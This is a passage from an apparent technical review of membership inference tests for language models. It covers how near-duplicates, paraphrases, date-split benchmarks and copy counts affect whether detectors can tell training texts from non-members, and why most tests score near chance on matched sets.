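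The 99.70% false-positive rate comes from a detector with unusually good information and a threshold tailored to each passage. With one threshold for all passages, the rate was 61%. At a nominal 5% error rate it was 88%, while the controls stayed at 1.2%. Four other scores, including two popular ones based on a text's least probable tokens, gave false-positive rates from 58% to 97% at the same nominal 5%. The problem also appeared with GPT-2 and Wikipedia passages, where near-duplicates raised the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81% at a nominal 1%.

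The obvious remedy is to remove near-duplicates before training, as developers commonly do. Liu, Liu and colleagues removed those with a similarity of 0.80 or more and retrained the models. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the detector still flagged 92% of absent passages whose closest near-duplicate scored between 0.50 and 0.70, and 99% of those between 0.70 and 0.80. The weaker near-duplicates that the filter left in the data were enough to trigger the detector.

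Overall error depends on how common near-duplicates are. If a fraction π of the absent texts have them,

overall false-positive rate = (1 − π) · (rate without near-duplicates) + π · (rate with them).

Even if only one absent text in ten has near-duplicates, the single-threshold figures give an overall rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 61%, or about 7%, instead of the intended 1%.

An auditor could correct for this by including the near-duplicates when setting the threshold, but would first have to find them. In a test with eight near-duplicates per passage and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 70% when the auditor knew of one near-duplicate, 19% with two, and 6% with four. For a model trained on much of the web, nobody can be confident of having found half the versions of a news story.

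All these results come from fine-tuned models, which limits how far the percentages apply. The team trained on the selected passages and only about 6,000 others, so each selected passage could leave a clear trace. Without near-duplicates, the detector was almost perfect on individual passages. Duan and colleagues found that detectors do far worse on ordinary pretraining data. A near-duplicate among trillions of pretraining tokens may barely change the loss, so a detector might not flag it.

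The method has this flaw with or without fine-tuning. A researcher who sets a threshold using texts without near-duplicates has no control over the error rate for texts that have them. The experiment shows that this error rate can be very high when the model retains enough of its training data.

It also matters what the researcher wanted to know. In a copyright case about one newspaper's version of a story, flagging that version because the model trained on another newspaper's copy is a serious mistake. For someone studying memory, the detector may have been right, since the model had learned most of the wording. The non-member label was then accurate but misleading. Liu, Liu and colleagues could in fact detect near-duplicates more reliably than the exact text:

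| Comparison on CC-News | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Exact text only, against neither | 0.87 |
| Near-duplicates only, against neither | 0.98 |
| Both, against near-duplicates only | 0.75 |

One recommendation is that auditors report exposure to a group of similar texts, and say whether the exact text was in the training data only if they can rule out near-duplicates.

### Why the exact wording still adds something

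The AUC of 0.75 in the last row shows that the exact text had some effect of its own on the model, even among near-duplicates. This effect depends on the kind of task the model learns.

A classifier learns to predict one label for each example. Once near-duplicates with the same label have made it confident, its error on the exact example is already small, so training on that example changes the model little. Liu, Liu and colleagues saw this with a model that classifies small images. For the images whose presence in training was easiest to detect, adding eight near-duplicates cut the gap between "present" and "absent" scores from 1.34 standard deviations to 0.10.

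A language model has to predict every token of a passage. A near-duplicate with "vehicles" in place of "traffic" doesn't make "traffic" more probable at that point, and seeing the shared words again can still improve the model's predictions of them. In the tests with Wikipedia passages, adding the exact passage to a set with eight near-duplicates lowered the loss by an average of 0.08 per token. The drop was spread fairly evenly over the tokens tested rather than concentrated in a few distinctive words. Even with eight exact copies already in the data, the team could usually detect a ninth.

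To check that the task caused the difference, the team trained one GPT-2 model to classify news texts by topic and another to predict the next token, using the same texts and the same machine-written paraphrases as near-duplicates. With the paraphrases present, the AUC for the exact text was 0.53 for the classifier and 1.00 for the language model.

That contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because the classifier's AUC was only 0.61 without paraphrases, which left little signal to lose. The paraphrases also shared almost no five-token sequences with the originals, so they could hardly have taught the language model the exact wording. The CC-News result, where the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.75, is more informative about ordinary near-duplicates because those passages did share wording.

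Near-duplicates affect how researchers measure memorisation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures how much a text is memorised by the difference in performance on it between models trained with the text and models trained without it. Among about 38,000 texts with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39), and the models trained without the text had usually trained on its near-duplicates. A text that a model has learned well from many versions can therefore get a low score, because removing one version changes little.

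### Memory assembled from fragments

Some near-duplicates help a model retain a text more than others. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured these differences in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens, so that no earlier copies would exist, and tossed a coin to decide which to use in training. They added each chosen passage to the training data once, along with altered versions that they call fuzzy duplicates. They then continued pretraining four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and ran a membership test on the original passages.

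To put the result on a common scale, they trained other models on different numbers of exact copies. They found how many exact copies raised the AUC as much as a set of altered versions did, then divided that number by the size of the set. This ratio, ρ, is the average effect of one altered version, measured in exact copies. A ρ of 1 means an altered version had the same effect as an exact copy, and 0 means it had no effect.

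Versions with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced had a ρ of 0.60 to 0.65, depending on the model, so two such versions increased retention more than one exact copy did. Even with half the tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.13 and 0.19. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens gave a ρ of 0.83. Reversing the relative order of just 10% of token pairs lowered ρ more, to about 0.53.

Shilov and colleagues call it mosaic memory when a model pieces a passage together from overlapping fragments. They suspect that models can ignore irrelevant insertions because the attention mechanism gives earlier tokens different weights, but they have not shown this.

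They also looked for fuzzy duplicates in SlimPajama, a public training corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and scanned 5% of the corpus for altered versions. Scaling up to the whole corpus, they estimated that the average sequence had about 4,000 altered versions within 14 edits. Their experiments suggest a ρ of at least 0.6 at that distance, so those versions would count as much as at least 2,400 exact copies, over twice the 1,000 or so that actually occurred.

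The team chose the 100 sequences for being repeated so often, so they are not typical. Such repetition isn't rare, though, since more than 700,000 sequences in the corpus occur at least 1,000 times. In an earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), the same researchers found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences they examined in the Pile also had a fuzzy duplicate with at most four tokens replaced.

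SlimPajama, for example, contains a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow nearly the same template, with a different name and a few different facts in each. A model trained on thousands of them will easily predict most of the article on one more commune, and a tolerant definition would count that article as a member. The model may still be unable to give the commune's population. If articles about bridges also follow a template, a model could predict most of a new one without being able to give the bridge's opening date, since a date takes up only a token or two.

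### Paraphrases and rewritten training data

Paraphrases leave much weaker traces than near-duplicates. Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the near-duplicates of their CC-News passages with eight machine-written paraphrases each, chosen to share as little wording as possible with the original. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the detector flagged 10% of absent passages, compared with 88% for near-duplicates with the same score and the same kind of threshold. The effect may be small partly because the models went through the CC-News data only once. In the GPT-2 experiment, where the models went through the data several times, the presence of paraphrases was clearly detectable, with an AUC of 0.89.

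Shilov and colleagues found that one paraphrase was worth between 0.13 and 0.34 of an exact copy, depending on which model had written it. The paraphrases that counted for most were also those that kept the most wording:

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Shared four-token sequences, on average | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

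Replacing 20 of the 100 tokens at random, which garbles the meaning, also gave a ρ of 0.34. Shilov and colleagues conclude that shared wording matters much more than shared meaning, but they say the balance might differ in larger models trained from scratch.

But their test measures how well a model retains one string of tokens. A model could learn from a paraphrase that the bridge opened in 1931 without getting any better at recognising the original sentence. A low ρ is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can answer the question from memory.

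Results on paraphrased test sets are harder to interpret. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* reports detector scores on both the original and paraphrased versions of WikiMIA, a benchmark of old and new Wikipedia articles. Averaged over five models, the AUC of plain loss fell only from 0.645 to 0.637. On a similar benchmark of old and new Stack Exchange posts, it fell from 0.589 to 0.551, which is a loss of over two-fifths of its margin above chance. A detector that does almost as well on reworded texts may be detecting what the model retained of their content, or it may be detecting their subject or date, which rewording doesn't change.

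Rewording is a practical problem for benchmarks. Shilov and colleagues point out that filters based on 13-token sequences, which OpenAI used when it evaluated GPT-3, miss fuzzy duplicates of test questions. Changing one token in every 13, or about 8 in 100, is enough to get past such a filter. In their experiments, a version with 10 tokens in 100 replaced still had around 0.6 of the effect of an exact copy. The OLMo-Detect team's held-out maths problems also passed a 13-token test. This makes it unlikely that the training data contained long stretches of them word for word, but it doesn't rule out translations or versions with different names or numbers.

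Developers can also create this situation by having a language model rewrite web pages and then pretraining on the rewritten versions. Suppose a developer does this with the encyclopedia paragraph about the bridge and discards the original. The training data then contains the date, 1931, perhaps several times if the developer made several versions, but not the paragraph's original wording. An exact search finds no match, and if the rewriting was thorough, neither does a search for shared n-grams. The paragraph is a non-member under every rule in the table, yet the model may be able to give the date without any document in the prompt.

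Researchers have to compare meaning to find this kind of exposure. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) does this for the Pile, in addition to counting exact duplicates. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counts the training sequences whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the target's. It separately counts how many of these also have similar wording. This kind of search could find the rewritten paragraph about the bridge. It could also return paragraphs about other bridges that opened in other years, so somebody would still have to check whether any match gives the date.

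## Why do membership tests fall to near chance once the two sets of texts are matched?

The first membership tests for large language models seemed to work well, but researchers had mostly tried them on date-based labels, which count old texts as members and new ones as non-members. When researchers drew both groups from the same source and period, most scores fell almost to 0.5, or chance level, even where the labels were certainly correct.

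### How the tests score a text

The common tests all start from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a text. Take the opening of the sentence about the road bridge, and treat each word as a token. Suppose that the model's surprise at each token, −log p, is as follows (the figures are invented):

| The | bridge | opened | to | traffic | in | May | 1931 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
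| 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The loss is the average, 18.0 / 8 = 2.25, and the simplest test uses only this number. Duan and colleagues compared that test with four others, which try to correct for how predictable a text would be even to a model that hadn't trained on it. In all five, a lower score counts as evidence of membership.

A reference test subtracts the loss that a second model gives the same text:

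score(x) = loss(x; M) − loss(x; M_ref).

If the second model's loss is 2.40, the score is −0.15. Ideally, the second model was trained on the same kind of text but not on this text. That is hard to arrange because developers all collect their data from the same web. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models, but most worked poorly, and combining all of them also worked poorly.

A compression test divides a text's loss per token by the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. If the sentence has a loss of 2.25 and compresses to 50 bytes, its score is 2.25 / 50 = 0.045. Repetitive text has a low loss, but it also compresses to a small size, so the division raises its score again. Compressed size grows with length but loss per token does not, so the test makes sense only for texts of similar length.

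Min-K% averages the surprise over only the k% least probable tokens. With k = 25, those are two of the eight tokens here, "bridge" and "1931", and the score is (5.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 4.5. The idea is that a text outside the training set usually contains a few words with very low probability under the model, and that training on the text raises their probability.

The neighbourhood test compares the text with slightly altered versions of itself, made by swapping a few words for similar ones:

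score(x) = loss(x) − average loss of the altered versions.

If the altered versions have an average loss of 2.75, the score is −0.50. Altering any fluent sentence raises its loss, but should raise it more if the sentence was in the training data.

All five tests look for a small drop in loss among texts whose losses differ greatly anyway. A simple model shows why this makes them so sensitive to the choice of non-members. Suppose that non-members' losses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that training lowers each member's loss by δ. Then

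AUC = Φ(δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, the AUC is 0.51. Now replace the non-members with texts that are harder for the model by 0.3, perhaps because they describe later events. The gap between the groups becomes 0.32 and the AUC rises to 0.67, although the model and the members are the same. A better test could also raise the AUC, by removing some of the natural variation. If it cut σ to 0.05, the AUC on the original matched sets would be 0.61. These figures are invented too, but all three situations occur in the experiments below.

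### From date-split sets to MIMIR

The researchers who created WikiMIA, the benchmark of old and new Wikipedia articles, also invented Min-K%. They reported that Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and 0.88 on their book excerpts for GPT-3. Other teams adopted the same data or built similar sets. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counted at least ten new tests in 2024 alone, most of them evaluated on members and non-members collected after the model's release.

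Duan and colleagues took both groups from the Pile, the Pythia models' training corpus. The Pile's makers had set some documents aside at random as a test set. From each of seven domains, Duan and colleagues took 1,000 training documents as members and 1,000 held-out documents as non-members, and cut them all to at most 200 words. They first removed held-out documents that shared more than 80% of their 13-token sequences with the training data. They called the resulting benchmark package MIMIR. These are the AUCs for Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters:

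| Domain | Loss, 160M | Loss, 12B | Reference, 160M | Reference, 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.504 | 0.516 | 0.515 | 0.579 |
| General web pages | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.497 | 0.582 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.516 | 0.559 |
| arXiv papers | 0.507 | 0.527 | 0.486 | 0.555 |
| Maths questions (DM Mathematics) | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.523 | 0.512 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.492 | 0.518 | 0.490 | 0.565 |
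| Code from GitHub | 0.638 | 0.678 | 0.591 | 0.559 |
| Whole Pile | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.511 | 0.558 |

Outside GitHub, no test reached 0.6 on any model. Scores tended to rise slowly with model size. Across the whole Pile, the reference test's score rose by less than 0.05 when the model was 75 times as large.

Duan and colleagues then changed the non-members while keeping the members' source the same. They replaced the held-out Wikipedia texts with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the plain loss test's score rose from 0.516 to 0.680 and the reference test's from 0.579 to 0.796. With arXiv papers, scores generally rose as the non-members' dates got later. A team that had tested only on the newer articles would have concluded that the reference test worked well.

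In another experiment, they kept only those held-out texts that shared at most 20% of their seven-token sequences with the training data. This is a severe cut. The average overlap was 39% for arXiv papers, 41% for biomedical papers, 73% for maths questions and 77% for GitHub code. Scores rose sharply again, with plain loss going from 0.506 to 0.780 on biomedical papers. Duan and colleagues connect the two experiments, since newer articles also overlap less with the training data. The average for the new Wikipedia articles was 13.9%. (For ordinary held-out Wikipedia text, they give 32.5% in one section and 39.3% in another.)

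They warn against treating the 20% filter as an improvement to the benchmark. The filter selects the held-out texts least like the training data, so the two groups no longer come from the same distribution.

### Guessing the label without the model

In June 2024, two teams independently showed how easily members could be told from non-members in the date-split sets. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to predict the labels of eight published datasets without using any language model. On WikiMIA, they first used a rule that needs no training and labels a text a member if the latest date in it is before 2023. With 5% of non-members wrongly flagged, the rule identified 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published test. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words a text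 contains, and it identified 94.7%.

Blind methods beat the best published result on all eight datasets, though sometimes only just:

| Dataset | Measure | Best membership test | Blind method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
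| Duan and colleagues' later Wikipedia articles | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The comparison is slightly unfair because the bag-of-words classifier learned from labelled examples and most of the published tests did not, but the date rule had no such advantage on WikiMIA. On the book excerpts, a classifier could also have learned to recognise an author's characters, so Das and colleagues repeated the experiment with no author in both the training and test portions. The blind AUC fell to 0.803, still far above chance.

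The arXiv comparison in the last row shows that the two groups can differ in wording even when they come from consecutive months. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and a major computer-vision conference had its deadline that month. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a term from that conference's template.

Meeus and colleagues trained their own bag-of-words classifier, which scored an AUC of 0.988 on WikiMIA's 32-token excerpts and 0.994 on its 128-token excerpts. The most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023". Members of the same team had tried to avoid such date clues in an earlier dataset by using only books originally published between 1850 and 1910 in both groups. The blind classifier still scored 0.997, mainly by spotting changes over the years in the boilerplate that Project Gutenberg adds to its files. After the first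 and last tenth of each book were removed, it scored 0.889. Its clues included old spellings and racist terms, which were less common in the more recently uploaded books.

When the blind score is good, we can't tell from the score of Min-K% or any other test whether the test was detecting membership or dates.

Meeus and colleagues also ran their classifier on MIMIR. Setting its AUCs beside those that Duan and colleagues got from plain loss on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model clears up two puzzles:

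| Domain | Loss, ordinary held-out texts | Blind, same texts | Loss, low-overlap texts only | Blind, same texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.580 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.525 | 0.574 | 0.539 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.501 | 0.787 | 0.730 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.679 | 0.878 | 0.860 |

On GitHub, the one domain where the tests had seemed to work, a classifier did equally well without using the model's outputs. Code repeats so much that even the mild 80% filter had removed most ordinary held-out files and left the unusual ones. On a random sample of GitHub files from the Pile, the same classifier scored 0.507.

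A low-overlap filter raises the loss scores a lot, but the blind scores rise almost as far, so much of the gain probably comes from a difference in the texts. Wikipedia is a partial exception, since its loss score rose by 0.150 and its blind score by only 0.064. But the blind scores come from a word-counting classifier, which misses many kinds of difference, so this gap is not good evidence of membership either.

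### Matched sets in 2026

These 2024 results come from older models and only a handful of tests. OLMo-Detect, published by Shi and colleagues in October 2026, is the most thorough comparison discussed here. It applies 18 tests to four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using data from all three stages of their training.

Shi and colleagues matched members to non-members in up to three ways. To match quality, they used the model developers' filters. The OLMo 2 developers had scored web pages with a quality classifier and discarded those below a cutoff, so the team took non-members from just below the cutoff and members from just above it. The average scores were 0.01809 for non-members and 0.01811 for members. Where texts had dates, the team matched the average date and the spread of dates. In the collection of academic papers, the average dates of the two groups are one day apart.

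A search procedure called simulated annealing matched the vocabulary of members and non-members in every domain. It repeatedly changes which texts are in the member group to bring that group's word frequencies as close as possible to the non-members'. It sometimes accepts a change that worsens the match, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre solution. The final groups also had equal numbers of texts and almost equal numbers of tokens. A bag-of-words classifier then scored between 0.48 and 0.52 in every domain, with an average of 0.50.

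On these sets, the best average AUC was 0.68, and the 15 tests that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58. The winner was the compression test, one of the oldest and simplest. These are the results for the tests described above, averaged over model sizes:

| Test | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Compression | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
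| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

No test had an average AUC above 0.61 on pretraining data. The high scores in the later stages come mostly from curated maths. The eight most effective tests averaged 0.88 on GSM8K school maths problems, 0.90 and 0.74 on two sets of maths problems from post-training, and 0.59 on everything else. Web pages about maths scored only 0.57, so mathematical content isn't the reason for the high scores. Once Shi and colleagues left out the curated sets, the three stages differed by no more than 0.06.

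They don't know why curated maths is so easy to detect. Repetition in the training data does not explain it, since the web pages in their sample occurred more often and were harder to detect. If their count covers only exact repeats, though, it would miss reworded versions of the same problems. The effect carries over to newer models. On OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, the compression test separated GSM8K members from non-members almost perfectly. Matching the two sets therefore brings scores to chance, or close to it, for most ordinary pretraining text, but not for curated maths.

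To measure the effect of a mismatch, the team kept the non-members and picked new members at random from the training data, matching only the number of texts and tokens. The score of every test they tried changed significantly in at least three of the seven domains, by as much as 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. For example, on web pages about maths, the score for plain loss rose by 0.29 while the score for the compression test fell by 0.31, with the same texts and models. A badly matched benchmark can therefore understate or overstate how well a test works.

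Three of the 18 tests are trained on labelled members and non-members. The best of them, a trained version of a test called CAMIA, averaged 0.68 when trained on examples from the domain in question, compared with 0.65 for the untrained version. It fell to 0.61 when trained on the other eight domains instead. Under the same change, MIA-Tuner, which adapts the language model itself to detect its own training data, fell from 0.55 to 0.49. These detectors seem to learn patterns that are mostly specific to one kind of text. Training on more labels helped only a little.

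CheckMIABench, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, gives even lower scores. It compares texts from before and after a checkpoint in shuffled training data, so the two groups needed no further matching. Blind classifiers confirmed this, with AUCs from 0.490 to 0.505. Some of them used word and sentence embeddings, which can pick up more than vocabulary. Six membership tests on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513. Five tests on the first OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, scored between 0.490 and 0.521.

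Wang and colleagues also explain why developers can't fully repair a benchmark like MIMIR after the split. Suppose a corpus contains two copies of a rare document. Deduplication removes one copy if both land in the training part, but both survive if they land in the held-out part and the developer compares held-out texts only with training texts. The two groups then differ slightly, even though the split was random. To avoid this, developers would have to remove duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it.

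It isn't clear why OLMo-Detect finds scores of around 0.6 on pretraining text and CheckMIABench finds 0.5. The models and texts differ. OLMo-Detect also excludes non-members that overlap too much with the training data, which could make the two groups easier to separate through differences that counting words wouldn't detect. CheckMIABench tests 1,000 texts from each group, so its standard error is about 0.013 and it could easily miss a true AUC of 0.52.

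### Faint traces, shared wording or weak tests

Duan and colleagues suggest that a single pass over a huge collection leaves little trace of any one text. To test this, they followed Pythia models through training, each time using texts from the latest 100 steps as members. The reference test started near chance and improved over the first few thousand steps, then gradually got worse as the model trained on more data. They argue that a model with many parameters and little data fits individual texts closely, and that more data forces it to generalise. They also found that tests improve when developers repeat the data, using models trained for up to 14 passes.

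They also attribute the near-chance results to shared wording. If a held-out text consists largely of phrases that the model has trained on, the model's loss on that text will be low too. This is plausible, and the experiments on near-duplicate news stories described earlier show that it happens in fine-tuned models. But the low-overlap experiment is weak support for it, because filtering by overlap also changed the vocabulary, and the blind classifier improved along with the membership tests.

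Maybe the tests are just not very good. They compare a text's loss with a crude estimate of how hard the text is, and most of the natural variation remains. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how much a better estimate would help. They used a method called LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack, which works as follows:

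1. Collect twice as many texts as the model needs for training.
2. Train many reference models, each on a different random half of the collection.
3. For each text, record the losses of the reference models that trained on it and the losses of those that did not.
4. Measure the target model's loss on the text, and compare how likely that loss would be under each of the two groups.

Each text is thus compared with itself, and it hardly matters whether it is a nursery rhyme or a tax form. The random halves also guarantee that members and non-members match. The team trained more than 4,000 models on web text for the whole study, and used 128 reference models in most experiments. With one pass over the data and 20 training tokens per parameter, a standard recipe for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget, the AUCs were:

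| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

A strong test beats chance on models trained for one pass, so the training texts left traces in them. Weak tests are therefore part of the explanation for near-chance results. Hayes and colleagues report that, for the model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose by 13.3% from one reference model to eight and by another 7.6% from eight to 64. Given the AUC of 0.683, a single reference model would have reached at most 0.56, which is about what Duan and colleagues got from their single reference model on the largest Pythia. Going from 128 to 256 reference models added almost nothing, so the method was close to its limit.

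That limit is still low. No model trained in the ordinary way reached 0.7, and the largest model scored 0.553. The scores don't clearly follow model size, and Hayes and colleagues had expected them to stay roughly level. The researchers passed 0.7 only when they departed from normal practice, for example by repeating the data or by training a model on much less of it than the training recipe recommends.

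It is hard to predict how well LiRA would work on a current model. The smallest Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which is nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Training on more data should make individual texts harder to detect, but Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to attack when the amount of data was fixed. Testing LiRA on such a model would require training 128 copies of it, which nobody outside a major developer could afford, and an outsider would also need its training data.

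Another approach, which takes less compute, is to train the tested model further. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) give a model the beginning of a text and use reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resemble the real one. They expect the model to improve more on texts it has already trained on. One of their benchmarks pairs earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so the subject stays the same. On this benchmark, their best method had an AUC of 0.606 with Alibaba's Qwen2 model, compared with 0.457 for plain loss and 0.454 for Min-K%.

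This may be another sign that the usual tests miss something. However, scores below 0.5 suggest that the later versions were slightly easier for the model than the earlier ones, so the pairs may not match perfectly. Yin and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.924 for arXiv papers with OLMo 3, but the non-members in that test are later papers, and the blind baselines have shown that a high score on such a split is weak evidence of detecting membership.

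The best-supported of the three explanations is that training leaves only a faint trace of each text, because even the strongest test scores below 0.7 under ordinary training. Weak tests explain much of the remaining drop to 0.5, which is chance. Wording shared between the two sets probably contributes too, but no experiment on pretraining data has cleanly separated its effect from those of other differences between the texts.

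### What a score near 0.5 leaves open

A score near 0.5 doesn't by itself show that the membership labels are false. CheckMIABench's labels come from the training order itself, and the tests still scored between 0.487 and 0.521. But any test would do worse if half the supposed members were never in the training data, and randomly assigned labels would give much the same scores as CheckMIABench's. A researcher therefore has to check the training data to find out whether the labels are true.

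A near-chance score shows only that one test could not separate these two groups of texts for this model, on average and within the sampling error. The model may still have retained something from its training texts. On the 140-million-parameter model, a test using a single reference model would have found little, but a test using 128 found a clear trace. The same tests can also succeed on one kind of text and fail on another, as they did with school maths problems and web pages.

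Even when a test succeeds, the model may be unable to reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the easiest member to extract, they estimate that the model would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the passage at least once. Training had detectably changed the model's loss on these texts without enabling it to recite any of them. The experiment did not test whether the model could state facts from them.

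## How many copies does it take before a model's loss shows that it saw a text?

A sentence that occurs once in the training data gets the same membership label as one that occurs ten thousand times. Both labels are true, but researchers knew by 2022 that the number of copies strongly affects what a model retains. It has been harder to find out how many copies it takes to measurably affect the loss, because text that is copied often tends to be unusual in other ways too.

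### Early evidence on duplication

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated large amounts of text from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often passages from the training data appeared word for word. On average, the models generated a passage with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy.

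Three membership tests on text generated by a model with 345 million parameters all had an AUC close to 0.5 for passages that occurred once in the training data. For heavily copied passages, the AUC was as high as 0.90. The best test still caught about 10% of the single-copy members while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members, so a few single-copy passages left a clear trace. But the model had generated all of these passages itself, which makes them easier to detect than single-copy text in general.

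Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, sampled training passages by their number of copies, from a handful up to about 900. They gave each model the beginning of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of passages completed by about the same number of percentage points. Making the model ten times as large added 19 points. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450, so a short prompt can miss much of what a model has memorized.

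Neither study can fully separate the effect of copying from the effect of the kind of text people copy. A software licence or a famous quotation may have a low loss partly because it is formulaic or because other texts discuss it.

### Counting the copies of a sentence

Nik Khah tried to find how many copies of a sentence the training data must contain before a model's loss shows exposure to it. He counted each sentence in the pretraining corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia with infini-gram, an exact-match search tool. He left out the first and last tenth of each of the six novels he used, because an earlier attempt with famous opening lines had given an AUC of 0.90 from loss alone. Sentences from the middle of a novel typically have tens of copies, which is closer to the number expected in practical membership testing.

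For most non-members, he changed one word of a member to a near-synonym, such as "house" to "cottage", and checked that the new sentence did not occur in OLMo 2's corpus. The plain loss test on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had an AUC of 0.60 for the mid-book sentences. Splitting the members by number of copies gives:

| Members | Copies in OLMo 2's corpus | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-book sentences | 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
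| Mid-book sentences | 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| Mid-book sentences | 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | median 1,192 | 0.83 |

The AUC falls slightly over the first three rows, whereas it would rise if more copies made these sentences easier to detect. The margins of error overlap so much, though, that the safest reading is no trend. The famous lines score much higher, but there are only twelve of them, compared with ten altered versions, and the 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98. Detection seems to get easier at around a thousand copies, but we can't tell from the table whether the cause is the number of copies or the fame of the lines.

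### The same sentence in two models

To remove differences between sentences, Nik Khah ran each sentence through one OLMo 2 model and one Pythia model of similar size. For each sentence x, he calculated

loss difference = loss(x; OLMo 2) − loss(x; Pythia)

count difference = log(1 + copies in OLMo 2's corpus) − log(1 + copies in the Pile).

If exposure lowers loss, the loss difference should fall as the count difference rises. Because both losses are measured on the same sentence, the effects of its length, subject and quality largely cancel out.

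The counts differ mostly from book to book, which leaves a problem. If OLMo 2 predicted Melville's prose better than Pythia does for reasons unrelated to the number of copies, the difference would look like an effect of exposure, because *Moby-Dick* is also relatively common in OLMo 2's corpus. Treating each novel as a single point gives only six points. The correlation across them is −0.94 for the models with about 7 billion parameters but −0.49 for those with about 13 billion, although larger models usually memorise more.

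Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same novel. The result was the weak correlation mentioned earlier, −0.084 for the 7-billion-parameter pair. He shuffled the loss differences within each book 5,000 times, and only 1.6% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least this strong. For the 13-billion-parameter pair, the correlation was −0.065, and 6.7% of shuffles gave one at least as strong. Exposure probably has a small but real effect.

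The same method doesn't work for famous text. The twelve famous lines include openings of novels and lines from *Hamlet*, the Gettysburg Address and the Psalms. People quote them so often online that any large collection of web text will contain many copies. All twelve were more common in OLMo 2's corpus than in the Pile, and by fairly similar factors. The ratio of the two counts varied about sixfold between the 10th and 90th percentiles for the famous lines, compared with 27-fold for the mid-book sentences.

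The comparison therefore has two problems, which Nik Khah together calls a pincer. Exposure has hardly any effect on loss when the two corpora differ enough for a fair comparison. The loss test works well only on famous sentences, and there the comparison can't separate the effect of exposure from that of fame.

### What a one-word change measures

The altered sentences seem to be ideal non-members because each differs from the original by one word and has the same author, subject and length. The original had the lower loss in over 90% of pairs. The typical gap was about 0.4 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

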